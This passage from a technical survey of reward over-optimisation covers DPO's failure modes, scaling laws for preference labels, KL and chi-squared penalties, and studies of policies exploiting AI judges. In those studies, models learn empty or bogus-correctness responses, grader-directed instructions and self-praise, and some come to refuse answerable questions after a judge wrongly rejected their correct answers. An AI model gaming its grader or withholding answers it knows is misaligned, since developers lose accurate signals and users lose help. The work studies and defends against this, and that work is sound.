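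All three methods showed the familiar pattern, in which the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. When the penalty was weak, most runs of the largest model did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model moved furthest and began to decline almost immediately. The largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. People labelled the training pairs but GPT-4 judged the results, so some of the decline may reflect disagreement between the two as well as fitting error.

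The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fitted these curves well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the 2022 formula, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

For DPO and SLiC, the policy's win rate had almost no relationship with its training loss or its accuracy at picking the preferred response in a pair. A developer watching only these usual training statistics would not know when to stop training.

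DPO can fail in this way because its loss depends only on responses in the dataset. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the dataset contains two contradictory labels, one ranking the first answer above the second and the other the reverse. If the reference model gives these two answers equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. The loss is therefore the same whether the policy gives each of them 50% or gives each almost nothing and nearly always produces the third answer, about which the data contain no information.

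Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so they leave much more room for a model to shift probability onto responses outside the data. In a small simulation with a single preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that weren't in the data. Both the preferred and the rejected sequence became less likely during training.

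### How much do more labels help?

AI labels are cheap, so one response to over-optimisation is to collect more of them. Aouad and colleagues worked out that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use. More comparisons therefore add little once $\log M$ exceeds $K$.

The law comes from a simplified model. Each possible response has a quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt. A base policy chooses among suitable responses without knowing their quality. For any policy that learns from $M$ comparisons and moves at most $K$ nats from the base policy, the average gain in quality satisfies

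$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof derives two limits on the gain, one from the KL divergence and another from the data. The base policy's choices are unrelated to quality, so its average gain is zero. A policy $K$ nats away from it can favour better responses, but a standard inequality limits the gain to $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. This limit is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

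The preference data limits how much quality can improve, because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ different responses. They provide no information about any other response, so choosing one outside this set gains nothing on average. At best, the policy can choose the highest-quality response in the set among those that suit the prompt. The average maximum of many normally distributed values grows very slowly with their number, from about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean for 1,000 values to 4.9 for a million.

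Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. With $M$ comparisons, a developer can compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which is 775 responses for 300,000 comparisons. The policy can then choose the best suitable response from the complete ranking. When $M$ and $K$ are large, the gain is within a factor of about 1.4 of the upper limit.

The KL divergence a developer allows should therefore grow with $\log M$. Allowing less wastes some of the data, and allowing more risks over-optimisation. The section on staying close to the reference model covers whether such a limit is enough protection.

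To test the law, the researchers trained reward models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on their gold model's labels. They then measured the highest gold reward achievable with each reward model, both with best-of-n and by reweighting the same samples to imitate the best KL-penalised policy. For the smallest reward model under best-of-n, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Across all ten combinations of model size, label noise and method, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained between 94.7% and 99.2%.

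There is strong evidence for very slow growth, but weaker evidence for the square root. $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest reward model, and did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. The square root was significantly better for the two larger models with noiseless labels. The fit held although the gold rewards weren't normally distributed on the four prompts examined. The experiments didn't include any policies trained by reinforcement learning or DPO. The law describes the height of the peak, but not how quickly quality falls after it.

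The table shows what the law implies about doubling the number of comparisons. The last column compares the gain from each doubling with the total gain from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

| Comparisons | Increase in $\sqrt{\log M}$ | Share of the improvement from 600 to 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 to 1,200 | 5.3% | 13% |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 3.7% | 11% |
| 300,000 to 600,000 | 2.7% | 9% |

The last doubling goes beyond the range the researchers tested. Its extra 300,000 labels would cost less than $3,000 at Lambert's estimate of under one cent per AI preference, so it might still be worth buying. But the returns keep shrinking. Doubling $\sqrt{\log M}$ from its value at 300,000 comparisons would take $300{,}000^4$, or about $8 \times 10^{21}$, comparisons.

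### Closer to the judge, not to people

Both sets of scaling experiments are designed so that the judge makes no errors. When an ordinary AI judge supplies the labels, the scaling law describes how the judge's approval, rather than people's approval, grows with the number of labels.

For the riddle about holes, Gao and colleagues' gold model gave the correct answer, "A sponge", a score of 0.48 and the pothole answer 0.55. A graph of gold reward would therefore show an improvement if the pothole answer replaced the correct one.

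The same thing happens in the three-answer example if the reward model has had enough labels to copy the judge's opinion exactly. Fitting error is then zero, but hard optimisation still reduces real quality to 0.40. An experiment that treated this judge as the gold standard would record a steady improvement from 0.55 to 0.64.

More labels could even make the policy worse. Answer C is rare, so a reward model trained on few comparisons might not have learned that the judge rates it slightly above A. If the reward model scored C below A, hard optimisation would lead the policy to A, which has a quality of 0.9. Further labels from the same judge would bring the reward model into line with the judge and lead the policy to C, the worse answer.

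*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) provides direct evidence that models can exploit a judge's errors. The experiments used reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems, with AI judges that had no examples or special training for the task. The judges were easy to exploit, and the exploits were ordinary wrong solutions rather than strange text designed to confuse a judge. In maths, an answer key can expose such solutions, but someone reading only the judge's scores would think the model was improving.

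## Which of a judge's errors does a model learn to exploit?

An AI judge can have many flaws that never affect training, because reinforcement learning changes a policy only through the responses that the policy itself writes. A flaw matters only if the policy writes responses that the judge misjudges and receives higher rewards for them than for its other responses.

The covariance rule from the previous section turns this into a formula. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's responses to a prompt that have some feature, such as a boastful closing line. As the strength of optimisation $t$ grows, that share changes at the rate

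$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where $\bar r_{\text{with}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{without}}$ are the average proxy rewards of responses with and without the feature. If the difference in reward is 0.5, a feature found in 1% of responses spreads at a rate of about 0.005, and one found in 20% spreads at 0.08, sixteen times as fast. A rare exploit can therefore look harmless for a long time and then spread quickly. A feature that the policy never produces doesn't spread at all, however generously the judge would reward it.

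*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, including answer-key checkers, software tests and AI judges. It concludes that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model being trained can find and reproduce it. In one experiment it cites, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of maths questions, and the model still reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% without the flips. In another, the grader's only error was accepting any answer that contained a particular word associated with computer code. Accuracy was below 1% at the end of training, compared with 86% without that error.

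The experiment with the code word comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), in which Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic. The model began writing program-like code and making up the output, rather than just adding the word to its usual working. When the grader rewarded a polite opening word instead, the model added that word to mostly correct working, and accuracy levelled off at 64%.

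Egashira and colleagues found that the most important properties of the rewarded behaviour were how often the untrained model produced it and whether responses containing it were right more often than average. Behaviours that went with wrong answers caused collapse if they were common but usually faded if they were rare. Rare behaviours that went with right answers could still spread, because training on correct answers also reinforced them.

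### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a developer can predict before training which flaw in an AI judge a policy will exploit first. Their prediction uses exposure, the expected number of rewarded responses of a given kind in each training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per step and $\hat p$ is the rate at which the starting policy produces the pattern. FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of problems on which it accepts the pattern as a correct answer.

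The researchers used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems. The only reward in training was the verdict of an AI judge that compared each answer with a reference answer. A rule-based checker with access to the same reference answers supplied the gold reward. The study covered 14 kinds of empty response known to fool such judges, including stray symbols, phrases that introduce reasoning but contain none, unsupported claims that the answer is correct, and text posing as an instruction to the grader.

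Only 19 of the untrained model's 174,760 samples were such responses, so the researchers added examples of them to a short round of fine-tuning, where each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three starting models so that every pattern appeared at every percentage. This separated how often the policy produced a pattern from how readily the judge accepted it.

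Both factors mattered in a later run with 256 responses per step. In 2.13% of its responses, the starting policy claimed that an advanced method had proved its answer correct, and the judge accepted this claim on 61% of problems. The exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3 rewarded responses per step. In another 0.59% of responses, the policy said that unnamed theorems would prove the answer. The judge accepted this claim on 90% of problems, for an exposure of 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90, or about 1.4. The policy exploited the advanced-method claim first, from step 60, even though the theorem claim had a higher false-positive rate.

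The main experiment had 36 runs and seven judges. Four judges each trained policies from all three starting models on hard and easy problems, which made 24 runs. Another nine runs tested the other three judges on hard problems, and three control runs had no seeded patterns. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind rose by at least 5 percentage points at two consecutive checks.

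This happened in 12 runs. The pattern the model exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six and the highest starting frequency in only two. In five runs, it led on neither factor. The researchers then ran six more tests with two seeded patterns each, chosen so that the pattern with higher exposure had either the lower false-positive rate or the lower starting frequency. They recorded their predictions in advance, and the model exploited the pattern with higher exposure first in all six.

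Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the model began exploiting a pattern after it had been rewarded for it between 234 and 804 times, so doubling the pattern's exposure roughly halved the time this took.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's own answers, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. They exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three runs. The more accurate judge accepted two of the empty patterns on over 60% of problems, while the other accepted them on 13% and 37%.

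All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. Under GRPO, a reward is worth more when few other responses in the group earn one. In a group of eight, if the judge accepts a share $q$, each accepted response receives an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and about 64% of responses to easy ones, so an accepted response had an advantage of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. An exploit also has to beat the policy's ordinary responses. An empty response that the judge accepts 60% of the time would do much better than ordinary responses to hard problems, but slightly worse than ordinary responses to easy ones. The hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

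Blocking one known exploit gave little protection. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule to reject the pattern that the policy had previously exploited first, and the policy began exploiting another pattern only 10 or 20 steps later than it had the original. In some other runs, the policy later switched from its first exploit to a pattern that the judge accepted more often. Exposure doesn't predict these later switches, because it measures only what the starting policy does.

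The evidence comes from one small policy, 300 training steps and patterns that the researchers planted, which made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs. Exploits can also appear without planting. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which 94% of responses became the same empty opening phrase, and an experiment in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into blank responses. A developer can calculate exposure only for patterns that someone has thought to test, and a larger policy may find others.

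### Adding a known bias to a judge

Empty responses are easy to recognise when read, but on open-ended tasks an exploit may be one sentence in an otherwise reasonable answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a testbed for measuring such exploits. One AI judge scores each response against a rubric, and another adds 0.5 to the score if it finds one chosen feature. The policy trains on the total.

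The researchers use the rubric score without the bonus, which they call the clean score, as the gold reward. To check this AI judge, two of the paper's authors graded a sample of responses by hand. The clean scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction following and health questions, adding one of four biases in each run. The biases favoured particular words, a warm tone, self-praise or a fixed three-part format. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were warm tone in instruction following and the fixed format in health, which the researchers suggest is because the model rarely wrote in those ways.

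They dated the onset to the step at which two measures had both passed their thresholds: the gap between the total and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring responses with the rewarded feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common result. The table also shows how each model scored on a benchmark for its task after training.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset step | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
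|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Health | Warm tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. It divides the odds of finding the feature in a response with a clean score above 0.5 by the odds of finding it in any other response. A value above 1 means good answers had the feature more often. Within each task, features with higher odds ratios took hold earlier. Wang and colleagues explain that training for real quality also makes such features more common.

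Six runs are too few to establish this rule, and the paper's additional runs count against a simple version of it. With a bonus of 0.3 or 1.0, the three-part format in instruction following had a higher odds ratio than the favoured words in health, but the policy began exploiting the format later, at steps 316 and 262, compared with steps 133 and 70 for the words. The growth formula suggests that a feature can accompany good answers and still spread slowly because the policy seldom writes it.

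The format was also slow to spread once it appeared. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained model produced the format 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely changed how quickly the format spread, so the policy's ability to write it seems to have limited the spread.

Every exploited bias reduced performance on the task's benchmark. The untrained model scored 31.7 on the instruction benchmark and 42.8 on the health benchmark, and training on the clean score raised these to 33.3 and 47.4. All three biased instruction models scored below the untrained model, as did the health model trained with self-praise.

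However, on Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark in which an AI model judges the responses, the instruction model trained to praise itself scored 10.5, while the one trained without an added bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the exploit also worked on Arena-Hard's judge.

They also built an AI agent to find the onset from training logs. The agent had access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean score or the bonus. It compared early and late responses, proposed an exploit, counted how often it appeared at different steps, and searched more closely around the steps where the count rose.

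Across the six runs with exploitation, the best version's estimates were off by 20 steps on average. A general coding agent based on the same model was off by 33. Two simpler monitors, which read a few responses at fixed intervals, missed exploitation in three of the six runs.

The agent cost about five US cents per run, which is cheap enough for routine audits. However, the researchers didn't test it on the two runs without exploitation, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. It also read the logs after training had finished, when the exploit was already widespread, and finding the onset in retrospect is easier than detecting it during training.

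### When a judge doubts a whole kind of question

A judge can also do damage by rejecting good answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) investigated which of a judge's errors affect a model's answers to questions that weren't in the training set. In 814 runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". The gold standard was an answer key, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked for valid answers that the key had missed.

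When a judge made errors about single answers, the policy mostly exploited them only on the training questions. There, the judge rewarded its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges would have, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. The policy had memorised wrong answers that happened to earn a reward on the training questions.

Correct verdicts also had little effect on how policies handled new questions. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a baseline in which the untrained model sampled 32 answers to each question and abstained on the questions where those answers disagreed most. Policies trained with the answer key were no better than this baseline at choosing which new questions to answer. The graders' knowledge led to only about one more corrected answer per hundred questions.

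A judge's wrong rejections spread much further when they cover a whole kind of question. With their default settings, the judges accepted so many wrong answers that policies hardly learned to abstain, so the researchers made them stricter. The strictest setting accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. At that setting, a judge based on Qwen3.5-9B rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama gave during training.

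After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals that it could name before. It still answered almost every question about the capitals of present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused, so it hadn't lost the information.

To find out whether the 12 training answers caused this, Yue and Vance built a grader that copied the rejections of a different judge, based on a Mistral model. They changed only the grader's verdicts on those 12 answers, out of 750 training questions. The table shows the share of known former-state capitals that each policy then refused to give, averaged over two runs.

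| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The researchers repeated the test with a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did. When this grader rejected all 12 answers instead of accepting them, Llama's refusal rate on former-state capitals rose from 5% to 90%. This is strong evidence that the rejections caused the refusals, because the rest of the grader was the same.

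The usual overall figures did not reveal the problem. In the lenient test, the policy with the blind spot abstained on 6% of new questions, and the policy without it on 8%. Strict judges also changed which questions policies abstained on without making them abstain more often. Per 100 new questions, their policies declined to give 25.5 answers they knew, compared with 26.6 for policies that abstained equally often but learned from an answer key with random rejections. A developer would have to break down refusals by kind of question to see the difference.

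The reward for abstaining helps explain why the model refused nearly all questions about former states, even though the judge accepted some correct answers to them. At the strictest setting, the judges accepted 13–45% of correct answers about former states and 54–92% of those about present-day states. Saying "I don't know" always earned half a point, so a policy that can tell the two kinds of question apart earns more by refusing those about former states and answering those about present-day states. This explanation is incomplete, because a rule based only on expected reward failed to predict the differences between judges.

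The problem extended beyond questions about capitals. Llama policies trained with the strict judges also refused 83% of new questions about which country a place is in, counting only questions that the untrained model had answered correctly and almost unanimously. Policies trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

A majority vote among five judges had the same blind spot. Yue and Vance set the vote to accept the same 35% of answers, and it rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers. Llama then refused to name 95% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Qwen refused 85%. Although the judges came from different developers, they wrongly rejected many of the same answers. For each of the four main judges, at least two of the other three agreed with 76–88% of its wrongful rejections. The section on ensembles discusses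 shared errors more generally.

Replacing the judge with the model's own majority answer worked much better. Before training, the researchers sampled 32 of the model's answers to each training question. If at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct; otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". Policies trained this way scored within 0.2 points of those trained with the real answer key on a 100-point scale, averaged over both models and three sets of questions. Llama refused to name 11% of the capitals of former states it had known, and Qwen 9%.

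This method fails when the model is confidently wrong. On one set of questions, Qwen's answers reached 50% accuracy only when at least 29 of the 32 samples agreed. A threshold of 20 therefore rewarded many wrong answers, and the policy scored 3.4 points below one trained with the answer key. A threshold of 27 eliminated this difference, but choosing it required some labelled questions.

The success may also depend on fixing the votes in advance and training for only 120 steps. Gupta and Joshi cite other experiments that took the majority answer from the policy as it trained. In one, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the proxy reward kept rising.

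### How the findings fit together

The three studies isolate different causes. Lyu and colleagues kept the judge the same and varied how often the policy produced each pattern. CHERRL varies which feature earns a bonus. Yue and Vance changed individual verdicts and measured the effect on unseen questions. None of the studies trained a separate reward model on the judge's labels, so the failures come from judge error.

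CHERRL's exploits began earlier when the rewarded feature accompanied good answers, but the empty responses in the maths experiments took over even though they were never correct. The growth formula allows for both results because it depends on how the total reward for responses with the feature compares with that for other responses. For example, if self-praise lowers a response's clean score by 0.2 but earns a bonus of 0.5, the response still gains 0.3. On hard maths problems, ordinary answers earn so little that an empty response can earn more.

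The studies also seem to disagree about whether exploits spread to new prompts. A wrong date helps on only one question, while a boast or an empty phrase fits almost any prompt. Yue and Vance found the same distinction in their experiments. When a grader rewarded long answers, the policy wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

The damage from wrongful rejections is harder to reconcile with earlier work, in which they mostly slowed learning. For example, Egashira and colleagues used a grader that rejected every answer in English, and one model learned to give correct answers in Chinese. But in the factual-question experiments, the policy had an easier way to avoid rejection, because "I don't know" always earned half a point. It's unclear whether refusals or vague replies also help a policy avoid rejection in ordinary chat. Yue and Vance tried to test for a similar effect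 with open-ended requests but couldn't, because the judges' wrongful rejections weren't concentrated in particular topics.

The studies also cover a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. All three studies discussed here did too, and only the factual-question study included another model family among its main policies. Model families may differ in how readily they exploit a grader. In one experiment in the review, after training on examples that included reward hacking, two Qwen models began to hack while Llama-3.1-8B resisted.

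Developers can still use these results to check a judge before training. They can sample the starting policy, measure how often it produces known empty patterns, and multiply that rate by the rate at which the judge accepts them. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 responses for this, about 5% of the number in one training run. Developers can also take the model's most consistent answers and count the judge's rejections by type of question. Both checks depend on someone choosing the right patterns and categories. CHERRL's agent can search the logs for exploits that nobody listed, but only after they have begun to spread.

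## Does keeping the model close to its starting point help?

Many exploits are rare in the untrained model's responses, so one defence is to limit how far training moves the policy from the reference model. Developers usually do this with the KL penalty in the standard objective or by ending training early. Both can reduce over-optimisation, but they reduce real improvements in the same way.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

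Suppose that 1% of the reference model's responses end with a boast, and that a boast adds 0.5 to the proxy reward without affecting anything else. With a KL penalty of $\beta$ per nat, the best policy multiplies the odds of a boast by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. Boasts appear in 11% of responses when $\beta$ is 0.2, 60% when it is 0.1 and over 99% when it is 0.05. A real improvement that is equally rare and earns the same extra reward would become just as common.

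A small KL divergence limits how much a policy can change. At $K$ nats, the probability of any kind of response can rise or fall by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. This limit is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats, but 100 points at 2 nats, which rules nothing out. Best-of-n sampling can easily exceed 2 nats.

Developers who penalise a model for moving away from the reference model rely on the proxy being more accurate near that reference model. This is reasonable for a reward model trained on the reference model's responses, so the penalty should help with fitting error. An off-the-shelf AI judge wasn't trained on those responses in particular and may misjudge them as often as any others. The penalty helps with judge error mainly by limiting how often the model produces exploits that are rare in the reference model's responses.

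Gao and colleagues tested several penalty strengths with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given distance from the starting point, the penalised policies had a higher proxy reward but no measurable advantage in gold reward, whatever the penalty's strength. A penalty made the policy settle at a certain distance, and stopping an unpenalised run at that distance gave about the same gold reward. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how far each update can move the policy, which may already have some of the penalty's effect.

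In a later experiment, the penalty improved results even with early stopping. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen 2.5 models to follow general instructions, using a variant of GRPO without PPO's limit on each update. They chose each run's stopping point from its win rate during training. The 3-billion-parameter model beat the dataset's own responses 44% of the time without a penalty and 53% with one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did so 22% of the time without a penalty and 28% with one.

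Some teams nevertheless leave the penalty out. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against AI judges for up to 1,200 steps. They used no KL penalty by default because they hadn't seen it improve performance. The policies trained against judges that scored responses without first reasoning about them over-optimised, as measured by a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, which served as the gold standard.

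Ackermann and colleagues note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped the penalty, but they did so with rewards from rule-based checkers, which are usually harder to exploit. In that setting, a policy that moves far from the reference model may have learned more. Kimi's developers kept the penalty to stabilise training. The penalty can also be very small. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a coefficient of 0.001.

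### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors have a heavy tail. A heavy tail means that the probability of an error larger than $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as $t$ grows. Huge errors are still rare, but much more likely than under a normal distribution.

The proof constructs a policy that seldom exploits the proxy but gains an enormous reward each time. Choose a target gain $c$ and a high threshold $t$, and let $p_t$ be the probability that the reference model's response scores above $t$. The new policy gives these high-scoring responses with total probability $c/t$ and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Each of them scores more than $t$, so together they add at least $(c/t) \times t = c$ to the average proxy reward. For high thresholds, the KL divergence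 is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{p_t}$$

With a heavy tail, $\log(1/p_t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. The gain is still $c$, which can be as large as we like.

The table shows how far the model must move from its starting point to raise the average proxy reward by 10 points, for a heavy tail ($p_t = 1/t^3$) and a light tail ($p_t = e^{-t}$).

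| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses above it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 10.0 nats |

Meanwhile, true quality hardly changes, because nearly all the policy's responses are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues also show that the few responses that differ can't raise average true quality much if true quality has a light tail. In that case, the average must approach the reference model's as the KL divergence approaches zero.

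Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous if they are unrelated to quality. In that case, weakening the penalty raises average quality without limit, provided that quality is light-tailed and has no maximum. But real errors often depend on quality. Suppose that quality follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy makes errors only on mediocre responses, those within one standard deviation of the average. These errors are light-tailed, with a standard deviation of 2, and average zero at every level of quality. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses that the proxy overrates, so selecting more strongly for high scores eventually brings average quality back to where it started.

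The researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, as were the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also used an automated search to find text that Starling would overrate. Giving the best result 1% of the time would have moved the chat model about 13 nats of KL divergence from its starting point and raised the average reward by only 0.026.

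These tests suggest that heavy tails don't explain the over-optimisation seen in practice, but they covered only two small reward models and could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that errors and quality are related. The theorem shows only that harmful policies with a low KL divergence exist, and training may not find them. An AI judge that scores from 1 to 10 can't produce an unlimited reward, although a policy can still exploit its errors within that range.

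### Chi-squared penalties

While the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1$$

A response that has become 1,000 times as likely contributes 6.9 to the average for KL divergence and 1,000 to the average for chi-squared divergence. A chi-squared penalty therefore penalises responses that were once rare much more heavily than a KL penalty does. In the three-answer example, always giving the rare bad answer C produces 5.5 times as much KL divergence as always giving the common good answer A, but 47 times as much chi-squared divergence.

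The penalty also changes which responses determine whether quality rises. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the average ratio, and is strong enough that no response's probability falls to zero, the best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(1 + \frac{r(x,y) - \bar r(x)}{2\beta}\right)$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the reference model's average proxy reward on that prompt. It follows that average quality changes by $\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(q, r)/2\beta$. With a KL penalty, progress depends on the covariance between quality and proxy reward among the *current* policy's responses, which can turn negative during training. Here it depends on the covariance among the reference model's responses, which a developer can estimate beforehand. The protection ends when the penalty is weak enough to eliminate the lowest-scoring responses. In the three-answer example, quality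 peaks at 0.878 instead of the 0.862 possible with a KL penalty, but a very weak penalty of either kind still leads to answer C.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee for any policy that gives only responses the reference model could give. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between proxy reward and true reward on the reference model's responses, and let $\Delta$ be the change in average reward since the start of training. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each reward on the reference model's responses, then

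$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If the right-hand side is above zero, true reward must have improved. The guarantee covers both judge error and fitting error, because $\rho$ measures how closely the proxy agrees with the true reward, whatever causes them to differ.

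Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the gold standard. They tried a range of penalty strengths, with five runs at each. At the best strength, the median gold reward was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the reference model and 9.16 without a penalty. In this test, using a penalty mattered far more than the choice between the two, which made a smaller difference than the variation between KL runs.

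What the penalty compares can matter more for agents, which act over many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a proxy that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Small changes in each dose led to very different glucose levels, so penalising changes in the policy's actions didn't improve on the reference policy. Penalising changes in the situations the policy reached, as well as its actions, cut the loss in true reward by about a third. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two penalties are equivalent.

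*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the chi-squared penalty to DPO. If $z$ is the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the method replaces $\log z$ in the DPO loss with $z + \log z$, and clips very large differences between the two responses' values of this expression. The $z$ term comes from the chi-squared penalty, and the logarithm keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation requires. For rewards between 0 and $R$, the best policy can make a response at most about $1 + R/\beta$ times as likely as it was under the reference model, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ under a KL penalty alone. When $R/\beta$ is 10, those limits are about 11 and 22,000.

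One of the paper's examples shows the effect on a dataset with gaps. The reference model gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, 0.5% of the time each, and the rest of its answers are worth 0. If neither rare answer appears in the comparisons, the fitted reward can easily swap their values. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO then gives the worthless rare answer 60% of the time, compared with 3% for the chi-squared method. The chi-squared method gives the safe answer 93% of the time, while DPO gives it at most 83% of the time, whatever the value of $\beta$.

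Huang and colleagues' guarantee depends on coverage, the average of the same ratio for the policy one hopes to match. If that policy always gives the same answer, its coverage coefficient is 2 when the reference model gives that answer 50% of the time, and 1,000 when it does so 0.1% of the time. The number of comparisons needed to match a policy grows in proportion to its coefficient. The chi-squared method needs good coverage only of the policy one hopes to match, whereas DPO's guarantee requires the data to cover every policy that training could produce, which is unrealistic for a language model.

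The researchers tested both methods by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared the model's summaries with baseline summaries. The table shows average win rates over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | Chi-squared method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
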